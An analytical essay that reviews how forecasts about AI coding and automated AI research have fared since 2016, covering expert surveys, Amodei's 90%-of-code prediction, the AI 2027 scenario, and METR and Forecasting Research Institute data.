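The present evidence supports both arguments, for different parts of the work. The old obstacle has mostly gone from tasks where a number defines success, so the failures of COBOL or CASE tools are little reason to doubt that AI will speed up the search for improvements in those tasks. METR's estimate suggests that at Anthropic it already has. The programming record is more relevant to deciding which number to improve or which question deserves computing resources, and the results from TASTE give little reason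 to think that models have overcome that obstacle.

An AI's poor judgement would not necessarily keep people in charge of research, however. Suppose one in ten of the ideas that the best researchers test succeeds, but only one in 20 of those an AI picks. The AI could find as many improvements for the same money by running twice as many experiments at half the cost each. Doubling the number of large training runs would be prohibitively expensive, but more efficient code might halve the cost of small ones.

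A few people with good judgement could also direct a large number of agents. Research could then become several times faster without AI reaching the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, which depends on what AI researchers could do alone. So the weakness that TASTE measures is a better reason to doubt a date for that milestone than to doubt that AI will make research much faster.

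## How forecasts about AI coding made since 2021 have fared

The failed forecasts that sceptics list predate today's language models. Since 2021, forecasters have also made predictions about language models and code for specific dates, many of which have now passed. These predictions are few, but they concern the same technology as the forecasts in dispute, so they may better indicate how wrong those forecasts could be.

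### Expert forecasts from before ChatGPT

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. She repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared both sets of answers with what happened.

In his tables, the column ending in "Year 50" gives researchers' median estimate of when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching the milestone. "Advance" is the number of years that estimate moved between the two surveys. A positive figure means that researchers moved the date later, not that progress came early.

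Two of the milestones are about programming. One was to "write Python code to implement algorithms like quicksort", a standard sorting procedure. Researchers asked in 2016 expected this in 2026, but Alexander dates it to 2021. Those asked in 2022 expected it in 2025, four years after that date. The other milestone was for AI to learn to sort lists of numbers much longer than any in its training. Researchers expected this in 2021 when asked in 2016, which was one year too early, and in 2027 when asked in 2022, which was five years too late.

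Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five, regardless of when they were asked. In the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved back three years.

The milestone closest to research was proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. Researchers expected AI to reach it in 2066 according to Grace's first survey, and in 2037 according to a later one. AI had done it by 2026, with proofs such as that of VP ≠ VNP.

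People with good forecasting records also underestimated AI progress. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which such "superforecasters" predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for high school students. According to a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, they expected the best model to solve about 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model solved 50%. Steinhardt's own forecasts for the following year were much more accurate.

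Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters showed no overall bias toward overestimating or underestimating AI progress. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

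That looks like evidence that AI improves faster than expected on tests and more slowly than expected in practice, though Prieto doubts that some of the other measures have much to do with AI. The computing questions, for example, were partly about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

### Amodei's forecast of 90%

Amodei made the best-known forecast about AI coding while answering a question about jobs. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, he said that in "three to six months" we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". That set a deadline between June and September 2025, but he didn't say whose code he meant.

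If he meant the whole industry, he was badly wrong. Just over six months later, the news site The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is a rough guide, but the true share would have to be more than twice as high for the forecast to be right.

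The industry may have come closer since. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the code the agents write.

If Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, his forecast came true about a year late. Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote closer to half of that code in October 2025. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new production code by June 2026. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90%, which LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported in October. If the company counted code the same way each time, AI passed 90% between 15 and 18 months after the forecast.

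Redwood Research had guessed 9 to 15 months, so its author was also slightly early, despite having seven more months of evidence than Amodei. He also calculated how much Amodei's miss should count. He read Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and thought his own more doubtful view had earned "a little over 1 bit" of credit. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right about AI coding should now favour the doubter by a little over 2 to 1. That is far too little to justify ignoring everything else Amodei predicts.

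The share of code is also a poor measure of what AI contributes. In the three months to September 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand and now contributes 4,500, of which AI writes 90%. The engineer would still write 450 by hand, more than four times as many as before. Few engineers probably work like that, but AI can reach a 90% share by adding to the code people write as well as by replacing it.

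In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. At about that time Amodei was claiming that teams were roughly ten times as productive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Anthropic's own employees estimated a speed-up of only 20% to 40%, according to results that the company published with its model Sonnet 4.5 and that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* cites.

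Amodei also forecast in the same answer that after twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". Some engineers reached that point. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code for more than two months. But Anthropic's average was only a little over 80% in June 2026, so the company was late again. Because Amodei said "may", this forecast can't be scored strictly.

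In early 2026, Amodei said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that his 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also called it "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He now distinguished between AI writing 90% of the lines, writing all of them, doing 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, doing all of today's tasks, and reducing demand for engineers by 90%.

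### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a newsletter and website about AI, surveyed 421 people on what would happen that year. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
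|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in open-source software) | 55%, or 71.7% with a model announced during the survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the survey's five benchmarks on which the median forecast was clearly too high. From a baseline of 71.7%, the score rose by a little over half as much as respondents expected. Different models had together solved 87% of the problems, so a limit on the achievable score doesn't explain the shortfall.

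RE-Bench is more relevant to AI research. It has seven open-ended problems, such as making code run faster on AI chips, and a score of 1 matches a standard set by human experts. The forecast was almost exact, although the final score covers only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI warns that the tasks give quick, clear feedback, unlike research in a company with millions of lines of code. The accurate forecast of the score therefore doesn't show that forecasts of automated research are accurate.

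Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Accurate forecasts for one year therefore do little to show which group is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

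Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, draws a more favourable conclusion. In 2015 he dismissed the people who worried about advanced AI, and he now thinks he should have listened. His examples include Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 he calls very accurate. They came 3rd and 14th out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. Some people in a group that large will rank highly by luck, so choosing the best performers afterwards exaggerates how good the whole group was. But luck is a less likely explanation for Wildeford's result, because he already had a strong forecasting record.

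The AI Futures Project made a more ambitious set of forecasts in April 2025. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes how AI might progress until the end of 2027, with figures for many of the steps. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. A year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace and 16 months at 75%.

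They graded their own predictions, but used a method that gave them a lower score. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75% or 84% in the first grading.

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. Progress on METR's time horizon for coding was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

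Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that AI's effect on software research was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they predicted. They also considered most of the scenario's descriptions accurate, such as agents that impressed people but often failed, though descriptions like these are easier to satisfy than numerical predictions.

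### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

The most important forecast from this period isn't due yet. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the US government a submission that discussed "powerful AI", its term for systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. A blog post about the submission said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", but the submission said only that they "could emerge" that soon. "Expect" implies a probability above 50%, while "could" is compatible with a much lower one.

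Redwood Research proposed a test for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI. Powerful AI as Anthropic describes it should be able to do virtually all AI research without people, as well as most scientific research and remote office work. If AI systems obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, the forecast was wrong. Automated AI research is the easiest part to check, at least for people inside the AI companies. In late 2025, Redwood's author gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

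He also worked backwards to find earlier milestones, so that people could judge the forecast sooner. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, research engineers would have to be working about five times as fast by September 2026, and AI would have to complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months. In December 2026, AI would take over virtually all research engineering. He himself expected a speed-up of only about 1.75 times by the end of 2026, with AI usually completing tasks that take a person nearly a day.

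The evidence so far is mixed. In October, OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, far short of tasks lasting months. But METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast suggests a much larger speed-up than Redwood Research's forecaster expected, since he had guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up progress by only 70%. Even if Redwood's later, lower guess of the labour needed to double progress is right, Anthropic's researchers are now several times as productive, unless something other than AI caused most of the acceleration. So AI may be close to the schedule in how much it helps people but far behind it in what it does alone, which is what the July 2027 test covers.

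Anthropic has started to publish figures that should make Redwood's test easier to apply. It estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, and it plans to update this and other measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). To meet the test, Claude would have to be able to lead nearly all of that work by the middle of 2027.

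The result could still be hard to interpret. According to Europa Press, Anthropic said in its listing documents that it didn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build new generations of models without meaningful human supervision, even if that became technically possible. If people are still in charge of the research in July 2027, outsiders will have to work out whether that is because the AI can't do it alone or because the company doesn't allow it to. Anthropic also warned that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

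### The direction of the errors

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result | Progress forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Python code for algorithms like quicksort in 2026 | 2021 | Five years too slow |
| AI researchers, 2022 | The same in 2025 | 2021 | Four years too slow |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Learning to sort much longer lists in 2027 | 2022 | Five years too slow |
| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
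| AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | 1.1 on RE-Bench by the end of 2025 | 1.13 | About right |
| Amodei, March 2025, for the industry | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" by September 2025 | About 40% on a rough estimate | Too fast |
| Amodei, March 2025, for Anthropic | The same | Over 90% in September 2026 | About a year too fast |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
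| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | A rising time horizon for coding | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace | About right or too fast |
| Redwood Research, October 2025 | 90% at Anthropic between December 2025 and June 2026 | Between June and September 2026 | Slightly too fast |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Due by mid-2027 | Open |

Most forecasts made before ChatGPT underestimated the pace of progress, while most of those from 2025 overestimated it. Forecasters may have overcorrected after the earlier surprises, but the later forecasts also came from different people. Grace surveyed a broad sample of researchers, while most of the 2025 forecasts came from people who already expected AI to transform the world soon.

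Forecasters overestimated how soon AI would speed up research and write most of the industry's code, but they greatly underestimated how much customers would pay for it, so the record doesn't fit a simple pattern of fast progress on tests and slow progress in practice. Spending on data centres has also exceeded at least one bold forecast. Matthews notes that in 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and the actual figure was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. Revenue shows that people want the tools, but it doesn't measure how much more software they finish with them. The evidence on research speed has also changed since Lifland and Kokotajlo called it behind schedule in February 2026.

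Company executives may forecast less accurately than independent forecasters, but there is hardly any evidence. Amodei's forecast for Anthropic took three or four times as long to come true as he expected, while events moved at two-thirds to three-quarters of the speed predicted in the AI Futures Project's scenario, but this compares one executive's remark with a long, carefully prepared scenario. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has forecast that AI will generate 95% of all code within five years, but that isn't due yet. Measured in years, the largest errors came from academic researchers with no reputation for hype, who expected progress to take longer than it did. Amodei can be criticized more clearly for calling his forecast "absolutely true" when it wasn't.

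### How many separate tests there are

The table has ten results, but far fewer are independent. The forecasts from 2025 depend on only four outcomes: SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench, the time horizon, and how much code AI writes. Two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high because of the same slow year on that benchmark. AI's effect on the speed of research is a fifth outcome. Forecasters were clearly too optimistic about three of the five. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone the same way one time in four.

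The forecasters also influenced each other. The AI Futures Project helped write the review of the AI Digest survey. Cotra took part in that survey and commented on both of Redwood's analyses, as did Daniel Kokotajlo. Redwood's schedule for powerful AI is largely the *AI 2027* scenario compressed into 60% of the time. If they share a mistaken assumption, their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

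All the 2025 forecasts with known results looked ahead a year or less, so none of them could have been wrong by decades, as Simon was. For longer forecasts, the size of an error relative to the length of the forecast is a better guide. An event expected in two years would take about two years and eight months at 75% of the predicted pace, but six to eight years if it were proportionally as late as Amodei's 90%.

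## What forecasters have concluded from the history

The people who argue from the automatic-programming record are mostly programmers, consultants and teachers, such as Thomas, Schwab and Gorelik, and they rarely give dates. Forecasters who publish dates tend to use the wider record of AI predictions, or no record of past forecasts at all. Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy covered predictions of human-level AI, not of programming tools. Davidson's formula counts the years in which nobody built AGI, but not how many people wrongly predicted it.

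The date a forecaster predicts doesn't show how much weight they give to past failures. Someone may expect automated research in 2045 because they think chips will be scarce, while someone who expects it in 2029 may already have added two years for past overconfidence.

### Failed predictions as a reason for later dates

Forecasters used the record most clearly in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated risks to humanity in teams that recorded their reasons. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) collects the reasons that concerned AI. One team traced its disagreement to how far back its members looked. Some extended the progress of the past year or two, while others pointed to about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had overlooked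 obstacles. Another team thought AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism".

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 for a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and quickly learn a difficult video game. It is unclear how much the past failures delayed that date, because the teams Hadshar quotes didn't quantify their effect. The teams also had little evidence. One relied on a Wikipedia list and on Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, and conceded that predictions had not always been too optimistic. Others noted that machine learning had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected, which favoured earlier dates.

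One team also cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who thought expectations of AI were often too aggressive. They base their argument in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* on how slowly earlier technologies spread. This differs from counting failed forecasts, because a technology can do everything its inventors promised and still take decades to change how people work.

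Their argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that AI can write most code. It is more relevant to predictions of how soon companies will stop needing programmers, although coding agents have spread quickly so far. Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. The argument is least relevant to AI research, because laboratories can use their own tools immediately.

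### The dispute over METR's trend

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, argues that the outside view doesn't justify expecting human-level AI before 2030. It mentions wrong predictions since the 1960s in one sentence, along with interest rates, share prices, and forecasts by experts and superforecasters. It includes interest rates because the author thought they would be very high if AGI were about to arrive.

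Most of the post is about METR's time horizon. METR had calculated that, if the trend continued, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. The author thought that inventing an important idea takes at least a month and perhaps as long as a doctoral thesis, and so expected human-level AI between about 2030 and 2040. But the trend doesn't support the later part of that range. The horizon was doubling about every seven months, so going from one month to a four-year thesis would take 5.6 doublings, or a little over three years, which gives a date between 2032 and 2034.

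The author also objected that forecasts of a sudden acceleration were circular. Coding tools would speed up the rapid trial and error that makes up much of AI research, but this would bring AGI sooner only if trial and error led to AGI at all. A reader replied that in about five years this kind of research had turned machines that couldn't talk into machines that could write programs. METR later estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast. This answers part of the objection by suggesting that the acceleration is real, but it doesn't show whether trial and error leads to AGI.

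Many of the replies concerned interest rates, and none discussed the failed predictions. One reader offered an outside view with the opposite conclusion. Evolution took perhaps 200,000 generations to get from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, the reader argued, and the modern economy grows about 15,000 times as fast as the Palaeolithic one did, so engineers might cover the same distance in about 13 generations of AI models. The comparison is far too loose to be useful, but it shows how broadly the phrase "outside view" can be applied. Another reader repeated Kokotajlo's 2021 advice to drop the phrase and describe the evidence.

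Kokotajlo replied that *AI 2027* was nearly finished when METR's paper came out. His median date for AGI had been 2027 when he started writing the scenario and was now 2028, partly because of METR's graph but mostly for other reasons. Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario with him, said that they expected the trend to speed up, partly because AI would help with the research.

The author then said that the outside views weren't really a "load bearing" part of the argument, and that people should be extremely uncertain about the date. In 2026 the author added a note to the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!" Neither the post nor the retraction is much of a test of the historical argument, because the author had given the failed predictions little weight.

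### How the AI Futures Project forecasts

The AI Futures Project doesn't discount its forecasts for the failures of earlier ones. It uses history mainly to choose between forecasting methods. In its December 2025 comparison of methods, it gave older predictions one sentence, which referred readers to a survey of how they had fared. It guessed that extending measured trends had worked better in the past than intuition alone.

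The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the computing power of the human brain have a "surprisingly good track record". In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around the same time Ray Kurzweil chose 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. But Moravec's first date was wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts will prove accurate only if human-level AI arrives soon, which is what the group is trying to predict.

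Kokotajlo also draws on the failures of sceptics. In the same update he describes the past ten years of AI as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". This is as selective as a list of failed optimists, because he doesn't count the limitations that have lasted. He does name two that may be real: AI systems don't keep learning from experience as people do, and they need far more data.

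The 2027 date started as an intuition. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland recalls that in early 2024 Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. He reasoned that developers had done little training on such tasks, so a few more factors of ten might be enough. METR's time horizon later gave the group a trend to extend.

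The time-horizon method relates the horizon to effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. The forecaster guesses what horizon an Automated Coder would need, then projects when effective compute will be high enough to reach it. The projection accounts for slower growth in spending and staff, and for AI speeding up the research.

The answer depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Lifland thinks it should, because going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks. If effective compute grows steadily, the first doubling takes d months, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, then infinitely many doublings take d/(1 − r) months in total. With d = 4, the horizon becomes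 infinite after 40 months if r = 0.9, but after 400 months, or more than 33 years, if r = 0.99. These values are illustrative, but the two values of r would be hard to tell apart with a few years of data.

A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's December post thought an infinite time horizon made no sense for a finite machine. The physicist argued that the time horizon could keep growing at a steady rate, since chess programs kept improving steadily long after they became superhuman. Kokotajlo accepted that someone could reasonably assume ordinary exponential growth along with a lower requirement for an Automated Coder. When he assumed exponential growth but kept his other settings, his model's date became five years later, moving to 2034.

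Forecasters disagree just as widely about the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In December, Lifland estimated about 125 years and Kokotajlo estimated three years, which he later cut to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that cut alone brings Kokotajlo's forecast date for an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

By August 2026 the group preferred to extrapolate the trend in uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. Lifland and colleagues describe a simple version that uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made engineers twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

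Nobody knows the present uplift, but the method is fairly robust to errors in it. An uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in METR's follow-up study with open-source developers, would put the date at May 2029. An uplift of 4, the average in an April survey of Anthropic's staff, would put it at September 2027. The doubling time is harder to check because it too relies on Anthropic's surveys. If employees overestimated their speed-up by the same factor in every survey, the trend would be less distorted than if their overestimates grew over time.

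The third method relates the leading AI company's revenue to its models' capabilities, then relies on a guess about how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was reassured that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But the methods are less independent than they look, because he chose the settings for all of them and they share the same projections of computing power and staff. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views.

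### Revisions in both directions

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | A revised model gave AI less credit for speeding up research before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected, and coding agents improved |
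| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | The group added the uplift and revenue methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | The same | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

The last row is for a harder milestone. Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible, so a forecast that missed because of a deliberate slowdown would not count as failed.

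The December update moved the typical run's date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, from January 2027 in the model published with *AI 2027* to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to AI having less effect on research before coding was fully automated. The rest came in roughly equal parts from new estimates of the model's settings, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. Some of the change came from fixing a bug, and corrections to the model contributed more overall than events did.

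One reader commented under the AI Futures Project's post that they trusted the group less after its forecast jumped from 2027 to 2031. Kokotajlo pointed out in the same discussion that his median and Lifland's were both already later than 2027 when they published the scenario. His was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Anyone compiling the next list of failed forecasts will have to decide whether to score the scenario or its authors' medians.

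In November the model turned out to be wrong in the other direction. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report a speed-up by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large at under 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate was too high, and the group mostly blamed the model.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several other ways of predicting when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave a date between July and September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate, and these had a median of February 2027. When they also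 required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates were later.

Most of the methods behind these dates depend on data from Anthropic, so the dates are less of a consensus than they appear. If METR overestimated the speed-up there, or if other companies are progressing more slowly, several of the methods will be wrong at the same time. The selected runs also come from the extreme end of a model that had just failed, and there is little reason to trust that part of the model more than the rest.

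In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder was about four years away, and eight months later he thought it was 15 months away, so the revisions don't fit the old complaint that AI is always the same number of years away. A forecaster who responds to evidence should sometimes move dates later and sometimes earlier, because if they could predict that the next revision would be later, they could make it now. But revisions of several years within twelve months show that no one should rely much on one date from such a model. Lifland's own range in August was suitably wide, with an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070.

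Lifland also discounts for past mistakes, specifically those of his own group. In 2025 he distrusted the model's date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder and chose 2030, which he later thought was closer to the truth. He explains in the August update that he therefore kept adding time for unknown errors in the new model, though less than before. The next large error was in the opposite direction. A forecaster who knows only that their models tend to be wrong has good reason to widen the range of dates, but weaker reason to move its middle later.

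### The same history with different definitions

People sometimes cite a panel with much later dates against these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which each group gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s.

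AGI, as the panel defines it, is much broader than an Automated Coder. It has to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost. It must also be on sale, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. An AI that replaced every programmer but couldn't do a lawyer's work wouldn't qualify. Someone could therefore expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and the panel's AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

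Definitions can change a forecast by decades even when the same people answer. In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast was a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. When Hadshar's colleagues asked them afterwards about AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, the median chance by 2070 was 13%. The respondents knew the same history each time, so their view of past failures can't explain these gaps.

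But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when an AI could match or beat leading specialists in almost every kind of mental work, which requires more skill than the panel's AGI. In November Lifland and colleagues gave such an AI between a 35% and a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's requirements on cost, sale and agreement might account for a few years of the difference. The panel also answered five months before METR's report, and didn't have to assume that companies go as fast as they can. Even so, the two groups seem to disagree substantially about how fast AI will improve.

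METR's time horizon lets forecasters answer a question with a shared definition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster chose 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The panel also expected a horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo estimated in April, the horizon would grow from there to eight hours before the end of 2026.

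The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has underestimated AI coding progress before. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved five while the best four earlier models had together solved three. AI had therefore improved less suddenly than the score suggests, but the forecast was still years too late.

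Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If overoptimistic forecasts from the 1960s are a reason to move today's predicted dates later, these errors are a reason to move them earlier, and they were made by today's forecasters about current technology. But the errors concern only benchmarks, and forecasters who underestimate progress on those could still be right about how long AI will take to master a lawyer's or an accountant's whole job.
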